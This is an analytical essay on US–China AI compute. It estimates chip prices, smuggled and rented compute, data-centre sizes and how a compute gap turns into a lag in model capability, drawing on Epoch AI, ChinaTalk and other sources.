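Some governments subsidise computing. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, covers up to 40% of the cost for approved startups, universities and researchers. By late 2025 it was offering about 38,000 chips of various kinds at an average of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per chip per hour. This very low price applies only to a fixed pool, so an Indian developer that wanted 50,000 chips of its own would have to buy them at the normal price.

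Several Chinese cities give companies vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting computing capacity. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. That would rent about 1,300 B300 chips for a year at the November 2026 rate, which is useful to a small company but far too little to train a frontier model.

In November 2025, press reports said that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. These chips reportedly need 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. A data centre that used 50% more electricity at half price would still pay 25% less for it than one running H20s at the full rate, so the discount removes one reason to prefer Nvidia.

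Cheap electricity does little to lower the total cost of computing, because electricity is a small part of it. A B300 with its share of the server and cooling draws around two kilowatts. At nine US cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical American industrial price, that costs 18 cents an hour, or 2.5% of the rental price. If chip prices doubled, even free electricity would offset only a small part of the increase.

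### What a dollar buys

Chinese buyers can also choose a Huawei chip, so performance per dollar matters more to them than the B300's price alone. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Huawei has published no authoritative price for the 950DT, and Epoch AI assumes $20,000. The B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second and the 950DT performs 2,000 trillion. At these prices, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much performance per dollar (0.34 trillion operations a second, compared with 0.10 trillion).

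Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text, and the two chips provide the same amount per dollar. The B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and the 950DT moves 4 at half the price, which is 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar for both. The B300's advantage per dollar in training falls in between. Most training still uses numbers of 8 bits or more, and in 8-bit arithmetic the B300 is only about 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT, or about 2.25 times as fast per dollar. All these ratios depend on the assumed price of the 950DT. If it costs $30,000, the B300 is better value on every measure, and in practice Huawei's less mature software adds to the 950DT's disadvantage.

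But a Chinese company cannot buy a B300 for $40,000. At the June price of $1.1 million a server, each of the eight chips costs nearly $140,000, and the B300 delivers about 0.10 trillion 4-bit operations a second per dollar, the same as the 950DT. At $3.4 million a server, it delivers about 0.03 trillion, less than a third as much. These figures slightly understate the B300's performance per dollar, because the price of a server covers more than its chips. American controls have thus helped Huawei in the way a very high Chinese tariff on Nvidia's chips would. A company that still pays the black-market price presumably needs Nvidia's software or faster chips than Huawei offers, or cannot get enough Huawei chips.

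### Paying more and getting none

When chip prices rise, the cost of a data centre rises by a smaller percentage, because the buildings, power supply and cooling cost the same as before. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and chips account for half of that. If chip prices double, the total rises by 50%, to $15 billion. A 25% duty on the chips would raise it by 12.5%. At five and a half times the normal chip price, the same data centre would cost $32.5 billion.

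A rich state, or a company backed by one, can pay an extra $5 billion if it thinks AI is important enough, and end up with the same data centre as its competitor. A cap on quantity removes that option. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's ceiling of about 50,000 H100s, a wealthy country could have spent more on engineers or electricity, but it could not have legally bought more chips at any price.

Even with a black market, a cap restricts how many chips a country can get as well as raising the price. China could afford 50,000 B300s, which would cost about $21 billion at $3.4 million a server, but the traders do not have that many to sell. Among the reports that Epoch AI collected, one vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time and another described a single order of 2,000, while a frontier training run takes tens of thousands. A buyer who tried to assemble that many would drive the price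 up long before finding them all.

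## How would dearer or scarcer chips lead to weaker models?

A developer that gets fewer chips, because of either their price or a cap, can run fewer operations in the time it has, and models trained with fewer operations are usually worse. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as a conversion of money into operations, which depends on the price of hardware, followed by a conversion of operations into performance, which depends on algorithmic efficiency. Dividing the chip market directly affects only the conversion of money into operations.

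Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so $2.5 billion buys 100,000 of them. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. At that premium, $2.5 billion would buy a Chinese company the equivalent of 62,500 H100s.

### From chips to a trained model

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is the product of four numbers:

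training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for each other or for repairs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8×10⁶, or about 3×10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 60% of the estimated total for training Grok 4.

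Low utilisation has the same effect as having fewer chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumes 30% utilisation for a large cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips, based on Huawei's own result with about 6,000 of them. He also assumes that failures and delays limit productive work to 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. Together, these assumptions mean the cluster would average 12% to 23% of its peak speed over a whole run. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips with the H100's rated peak speed would do between 0.9 and 1.8×10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

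A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, so a shortage doesn't put a hard limit on the model. With only 50,000 H100s, the developer could do the same computation by training for 180 days instead of 90. Cunningham calculates this trade-off for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that needed an estimated 2.4×10²⁵ operations. About 81,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would finish the run in 30 days, 50,000 in 49 days and 27,000 in 90 days.

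But if a developer doubles a training run from three months to six, either the model comes out three months later or the developer has to start three months earlier, with older methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, being three months out of date is equivalent to dividing compute by about 1.6, so doubling the training time is worth only about 30% more compute. The longer run also ties up the cluster for twice as long, so the developer can do only half as many runs a year.

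The developer could instead keep to 90 days and accept half the compute. Researchers usually approximate training compute as 6 × parameters × data, where the parameters are the numbers that make up the model and the data is measured in tokens. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training software works out the corrections.

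Scaling laws describe how a model's error has been found to vary with its size, data and compute. Error falls smoothly as compute grows, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Researchers' standard rule, based on these laws, is to increase parameters and data in the same proportion. Halving the compute then means dividing each by the square root of two, a 29% cut in both. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the full run would train a model of 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens, and the halved run would train one of 1.1 trillion parameters on 23 trillion tokens.

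Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham estimates that training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter would have taken about 33 times as many. A developer with few chips can therefore still train a very large model if the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

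Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how compute affects a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing for each model's developer and release date. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79. By that estimate, a model that would have scored 80% scores about 76% with half the compute and about 64% with a tenth.

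These are averages, and individual models vary widely. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th, so a good run on 50,000 chips can easily beat a poor one on 100,000. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but that figure comes from applying their regression to just two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. It is better evidence that a leader needs a lot of compute than it is for any exact percentage.

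### From a compute gap to a time gap

A gap in compute is easier to interpret as a delay. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it rises both when a developer adds chips and when its methods improve. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by the same factor every year and the follower has a tenth as much. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader had a tenth of its present effective compute. The time since then is

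lag in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The growth rate combines growth in computing power with improvement in methods. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Sixfold a year is a reasonable illustration for methods, in line with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying 2.5 by six gives 15-fold growth a year, so a twofold gap equals about three months of growth and a tenfold gap about ten months.

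| Compute gap | Lag at 7.5-fold growth a year | Lag at 15-fold | Lag at 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5-fold | 10 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 20-fold | 18 months | 13 months | 11 months |

The slower rate applies if methods improve only threefold a year, and the faster one if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020. Training runs have grown faster than chip sales partly because leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips, and that share cannot keep growing forever. If growth slowed equally in both countries, the lag would lengthen even though the compute gap stayed the same.

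DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company was 12 to 18 months behind the United States with a twentieth of the compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), which summarises a leaked transcript. The formula gives a lag of 13 months for a twentyfold gap in compute, which is within his range.

This agreement is weak evidence. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) warns that speech-recognition software produced the transcript and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. However, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, report that DeepSeek's institutional investors vouched for the transcript's contents. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives Liang's range as six to 18 months, which would fit almost any row of the table.

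The size of the gap is uncertain too. According to the transcript, DeepSeek owns the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper-class chips, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That would be an 85-fold gap, equivalent to about 20 months. But OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers, so the gap in compute for developing models may be smaller.

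With a tenfold gap, the lag stays at ten months as long as both sides grow 15-fold a year. If the follower grows only 10-fold a year, the gap widens by half each year and reaches about 34-fold after three years, when the lag is about 16 months. The two sides diverge gradually, with the lag growing by just under two months a year. The follower would then need about 18 months, rather than 16, to match the leader's newest model at that point, because its own growth is slower.

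A sudden supply of chips would instead help developers catch up. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that three million H200s would help Chinese developers close the gap with leading American models. If China already had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, its compute would grow 2.5-fold. At 15-fold yearly growth, that increase equals about four months of growth, provided developers got their share of the new chips. Sales on that scale have not happened, but by this estimate even a very large shipment would shorten the lag only by months.

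### If the two sides do not share methods

The most important assumption in these examples is that both sides use equally good methods. Any difference in methods multiplies the difference in chips. If the follower has a tenth of the compute and also needs twice as much compute for the same result, the effective gap is twentyfold and the lag rises from 10 months to 13.

The AI Futures Project expects methods to keep spreading, because researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and a competitor can learn a lot about a model by using it. Pilz and colleagues are more doubtful, because they expect large developers to keep more of their advances private. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Both views can be right if secrecy delays the spread of methods without stopping it. A delay of a few months would still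 matter when the lag from chips is only ten months.

Longer estimates of the lag depend on this assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing American advances to keep the lag to one or two years instead of four or five. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a four-year lag would require a gap of about 50,000-fold. No plausible chip shortage could produce that, so the longer lag makes sense only if China also lost access to American methods or progress became much slower.

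The formula also assumes that the follower trains its own models from scratch. If the follower can download the leader's model or learn from its outputs, the lag will be shorter than the compute gap implies. The formula further assumes that more effective compute keeps making models more useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and others catch up. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

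### What else compute buys

The final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, according to Cunningham. If the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s was exactly a fifth, the rest of the work would take the same cluster another 360 days. The total would be 450 days, so a developer that wanted to release a model of this size every year would need more than 100,000 H100s.

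Much of the remainder goes to experiments. Developers test new designs and data on smaller models before committing to a large run, and most ideas fail. In the leaked transcript, Liang attributes the difference in talent between China and the United States to compute, because Chinese researchers can run fewer experiments. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, similarly argued in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* that Chinese laboratories use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while OpenAI has chips to spare for exploring future designs.

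If the follower can run fewer experiments, its methods could improve more slowly than the leader's. The assumption that both share the same methods would then fail, and the lag would grow. If the follower's chips grow 2.5-fold a year like the leader's, but its methods improve only fourfold a year instead of sixfold, its effective compute grows 10-fold a year instead of 15-fold. In that case, the lag reaches 16 months after three years. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms and lists compute for experiments as one source of them. If so, a chip shortage may weaken models more by slowing research than by shrinking the final training run.

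It is uncertain how tightly compute limits research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in top research talent would speed up progress only 25-fold, because researchers would run out of compute to test their ideas. This estimate comes from a forecasting model rather than from observation. Liang told investors that research on chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, needs good ideas and very few chips. Lin thinks scarcity forces Chinese teams to make improvements they would not bother with if they had unlimited chips.

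After the main training run, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Cunningham notes that the chips spend most of this time generating answers, which separate copies of the model can do independently. This makes the work more like inference than like the main run, so a country with many H20s or Ascends is at less of a disadvantage than in the main run.

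Developers can also use existing models to write and check new training material, called synthetic data. Synthetic data becomes more valuable as training runs grow, because larger runs need more data and compute, and the supply of good human writing is limited. A developer without enough chips to produce synthetic data could run short of both data and compute.

All of this competes for chips with inference for paying customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer with few chips has to choose between serving more users now and training a better model. If it turns customers away, it gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips.

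### One well-supplied laboratory or a large national total

The lag formula takes a compute gap as its input, and the gap between two countries can be very different from the gap between their best-supplied developers. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas argues that the gap between developers is the one that matters. He forecast that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025. But he argues that China doesn't need parity if it can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans, much as a country can deter an attack with fewer nuclear weapons than its enemy.

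The distribution of American compute supports his view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute, all American, together used less than half. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. A single Chinese laboratory that could use all of it would have roughly as much compute as OpenAI.

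The AI Futures Project considers a less extreme case, starting with a fivefold gap in national compute. By the formula, that would mean a lag of about seven months. It then supposes that China pools two-thirds of its compute in one project, which would have 10% of the world total, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American project. The gap between the two projects would be 1.5-fold to twofold, or two to three months by the formula. The AI Futures Project itself forecasts a lag of three to six months. By the formula, pooling would shorten China's lag by four or five months, but only if the government could take chips from companies that use them for cloud services, recommendations and their own models.

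Pooling is also harder than it appears from Harithas's figures, because he counts chips without adjusting for their speed. It takes about 670,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s, and H20s and similar chips made up a large part of his Chinese total. Developers also can't simply connect chips from different manufacturers, because the chips use different software, number formats and communication systems. Cunningham finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model on chips from several manufacturers. Developers could still use the mixed chips for experiments and inference, which would free the best clusters for training.

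Harithas thought China could probably already build clusters to match the largest American training runs, which at the time used about 100,000 chips. Colossus 1 in Tennessee reached the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's flagship site, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of only 81,000 in August 2026. Harithas could still be right, because Chinese developers may have larger clusters of Nvidia chips at home or abroad.

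In the longer term, he expects pooling to fail once a single model takes millions of chips to train, which he thinks will happen by 2030 if present trends continue. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a frontier training run uses a tenth of a follower's national stock of chips today. If training runs grow fivefold a year and the stock grows 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year, and after a little more than three years the run needs more chips than the country has. Horinger is on course to fall behind in the same way. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, 1.7 times its August 2026 level. Over the same 18 months, the record for a single data centre would grow about sixfold if it kept doubling every seven months.

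It is less certain that training will need millions of chips. Kimi K3, which some Western commentators call a frontier-class model, took about a twentieth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If developers can keep getting such results with relatively little compute, a country could keep pooling its chips for much longer than Harithas expects.

American developers will eventually run out of chips to pool as well. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. Within five years they would have about 80%. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. A follower that had also pooled everything would be limited by the national totals that Harithas considers secondary.

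A country's total supply of chips already limits how many copies of a model it can run, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American total at about ten times China's. A country could match the leader's best model by giving most of its chips to one laboratory, but could then have too few left to run that model widely.

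## How much computing power does each country have?

By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Most of it belongs to American companies. Estimates of China's share run from just over 5% to about 14%, depending mainly on whether researchers count the chips Chinese companies own, the chips physically in China, or all the chips Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad.

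### Why estimates of China's share differ

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by working out from company accounts how many each designer has sold, then dividing them among buyers using disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent, and chips from most Chinese designers, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers no Chinese designer except Huawei.

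Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where the chips are. This works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory, in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI then adds an estimate for chips that China makes itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

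何 reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

A chip can count towards different countries depending on whether it is classified by ownership or location. If Microsoft puts a chip in a data centre in Norway, the chip is American by ownership and Norwegian by location.

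In April 2026, ChinaTalk published a broader estimate that covers every chip Chinese companies can use. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria added up four sources.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
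| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

This breakdown explains much of the difference between the three estimates. Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of the world total. That is close to the ownership figure, which covers the same chips. Other Chinese designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, add about 200,000 H100e and bring the share to 7%. Smuggled chips raise it to 9%, close to the 10% in the customs data, and rented chips raise it further to 14%.

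The match with the customs data is less close than it appears, because those data run to the middle of 2026 and may include only part of the smuggled hardware. They probably include some of it, since selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs officers than from American ones.

The ends of the total range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they will rarely all be extreme in the same direction, so a true 90% range would be narrower. But the method may have errors that none of the ranges reflect, and ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

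There are two rough checks on the total. A second analyst, Nick Corvino, estimated the compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Chinese statistics usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop, so this would be about 1.6 million H100e. The comparable figure from the table, without rented chips, is 1.8 million.

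Counts of known data centres give much lower totals. A Federal Reserve note (2026) uses Epoch AI data on individual clusters and includes Chinese systems only if researchers could verify them. It describes the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its infrastructure.

### Chips smuggled into China

Since nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, Epoch AI estimated their number in two ways. It used indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips left the legitimate supply chain, which it calls diversion. It used interviews with Chinese traders to estimate how many were on sale inside China, which it calls resale. Nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

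To estimate diversion, the researchers added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. The median assumption is that investigators discover a quarter of all diversion, so each chip that reached China in a known case counts as four. But the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and the evidence is not enough to determine it. The median estimate based on these cases is 530,000 H100e.

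Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although $510 million is the only amount the indictment explicitly says reached China. The other case involves the Singapore company Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China, according to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026). The model allows for the possibility that none did.

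To estimate resale, the researchers multiplied the number of traders by the number of chips each one sells, a method from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 traders, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They added chips that buyers had arranged to import without a trader, probably less than a fifth of the total. The median resale-side estimate is 700,000 H100e.

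To combine the two estimates, the researchers repeatedly drew a random value from each and averaged the pair, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The result has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a very high value from one estimate is rarely paired with a very high value from the other. The narrower range would be misleading if both estimates shared the same error, which they might, since both depend heavily on what journalists happen to find.

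Epoch AI's median estimate is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000. Its chip count is about 23% higher, and its average chip is about 19% more powerful because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Both estimates build on the CNAS work, so they are less independent than they seem.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, at the same price per unit of compute as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e, which is plausible for one route within a total of 660,000 H100e.

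The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis believes the flow has since become much larger. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, and a B300 uses about two. Assuming the 1.5 gigawatts also include servers and cooling, they correspond to about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips are H100s, or 1.9 million if they are all B300s.

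The mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records is weaker evidence than it first appears. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, but China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A legal server that travelled through a third country would therefore also create a mismatch. Prices are more informative. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are so expensive. These imports are unlikely to be licensed H200s, which have to pass through the United States.

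The analysts value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers, or about 550,000 H100e if each held eight B300s. Adding this to the 660,000 for the end of 2025 gives 1.2 million, which is consistent with the figure in gigawatts. So smuggling probably continued in 2026 at about the previous year's rate or faster. The analysts also think that even more chips reach China from the United States itself, in which case the total would be higher.

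### Chips rented abroad

Estimates of rented compute are even less certain. To reach the table's figure of about a million H100e, Zakaria listed known projects, most importantly a cluster that the cloud company Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He estimated a range of sizes for each and scaled up the total to account for unreported projects. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but the four large American ones declined to tell him how much of their compute serves Chinese companies.

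The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e from American cloud companies. It starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that these companies hold, out of 20 million worldwide. For the upper bound, it subtracts the compute that American AI developers rent and treats the rest as compute that Chinese companies could be using.

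Chinese companies very probably rent far fewer than 9 million H100e. Renting that many would cost more than $140 billion a year at the November 2025 price of $4.55 an hour for a B300. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. A million H100e would cost about $16 billion a year, which is a lot, but companies the size of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could afford it. The true figure is therefore probably much closer to the lower bound.

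The delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from using chips rented there for large training runs. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and a developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect results. ChinaTalk doubts that such training is possible because of the delay, but a reader of its article suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. A large, modern rented cluster may be better for training than anything the same company has at home.

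In October 2026, China's remote access to computing power seemed certain to grow. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a forecast that it would rise from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure happens to equal the estimate for all of China's compute in April.

The November rule on remote access has put that forecast in doubt. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects. So far these reports concern new capacity. Existing operators have until February to obtain a licence, so it is too early to measure any fall in the compute that Chinese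 companies rent.

### How far leakage undoes the division

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate. That is about 15 million H100 equivalents. Comparing that amount with the parts of China's supply gives a rough idea of how much smuggling and renting have changed the balance.

| What counts as China's compute | H100e | American lead |
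|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million | 11-fold |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8-fold |
| The same, plus smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 million | 5-fold |

Smuggling and renting together therefore double the compute available to Chinese companies and halve the American lead, from 11-fold to fivefold. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this shortens China's lag by three or four months, from about 11 months to about seven.

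The uncertainty is large, but the United States has more computing power than China even under high estimates for China. If smuggled chips were at the top of Epoch AI's range and rented chips at the top of ChinaTalk's, China would have about 4.8 million H100e, a third of the American total. The American figure includes some of the chips that Chinese companies rent, but subtracting all the chips they rent would lower it by only about 7%.

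Many smuggled chips arrive in small batches, and Nvidia will not service them, so it is unclear how many developers can combine into large clusters. Rented chips are often new and already connected in large data centres. But smuggled chips stay in China until they break, while the American government can cut off access to rented chips with a new rule.

Leakage would prevent divergence only if it kept growing as fast as the American stock. Smuggling grew that fast for a time. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, slightly faster than global chip sales grew. To triple again, it would have had to reach about 1.4 million H100e in 2026. The trade figures suggest 550,000, though they cover only some of the routes.

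### The largest data centres

Since a country's chips are spread over many clusters, researchers also measure individual sites. Huawei has not published the computing power of its Horinger campus, so Cottier and Bye inferred it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is a good guide to how much power a building can supply to them. The researchers measured the cooling units on and around each building and found four buildings whose cooling was dense enough for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be running by August 2026, based partly on blurred colours in the images that showed fans turning. The researchers inferred which chips were inside from when the buildings opened and what Huawei sold a few months earlier.

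Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in the United States, has the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s, which is about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger and about eight times the top of its range. Colossus 2 alone has about as much computing power as all the chips that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

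Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre regions and found two others that could match or slightly exceed it, Huawei's at Wuhu and VNET's in Inner Mongolia. They could have missed a site, but one the size of Colossus 2 would be hard to hide. A site that size would also need about 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

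According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in August 2024 was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 passed it the next month with 100,000 and reached 200,000 in February 2025.

| Horinger's computing power | Date | When the world record reached that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81,000 H100e | August 2026 | August 2024 | 2 years |
| 104,000 H100e (projected) | December 2026 | About September 2024 | 2¼ years |
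| 141,000 H100e (projected) | February 2028 | By February 2025 | At least 3 years |

By this measure Horinger is falling further behind, as the claim about divergence predicts. But two of the three rows are projections that Epoch AI bases on buildings already planned or under construction. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings. Huawei could also put newer chips into the existing buildings. And Chinese developers that train on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia do not depend on Horinger.

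Horinger also uses far more electricity than B300s would for the same computing power. Its 170 megawatts come to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e for a B300, including cooling. China has enough electricity for this, so chip supply is likely to limit such sites long before power does.

### What freer sales would change

Some of the strongest warnings about Chinese compute concern chips that the United States might sell to China in future. CFR forecast that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would have provided slightly more compute than Chinese companies had access to in April 2026, including rented chips. They would have cut the American lead from about fivefold to less than threefold, before counting new American purchases.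 CFR also expected such sales to help China build some of the world's largest data centres and compete with American cloud companies abroad.

Nvidia probably shipped only 60,000 to 120,000 licensed chips, 2% to 4% of the number in the forecast. They would have raised China's total computing power by no more than about 4%. Even if all 879,000 licensed chips had arrived, the total would have risen by about 30%, equivalent to little more than one month of progress.

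The Institute for Progress (IFP) considered a more powerful chip, the B30A, which Nvidia designed for China with about half the processing speed of a B300. A million of them would provide about 1.25 million H100e and raise China's total by almost half. Supporters of such exports argue that the sales would take customers from Huawei and slow China's efforts to make its own chips. If so, the imports would partly replace Chinese chips, and China's total would rise by less than the computing power of the imports. IFP rejects this argument because Chinese companies cannot make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing would probably reserve some customers for them anyway. On that view, nearly every B30A would add to China's compute.

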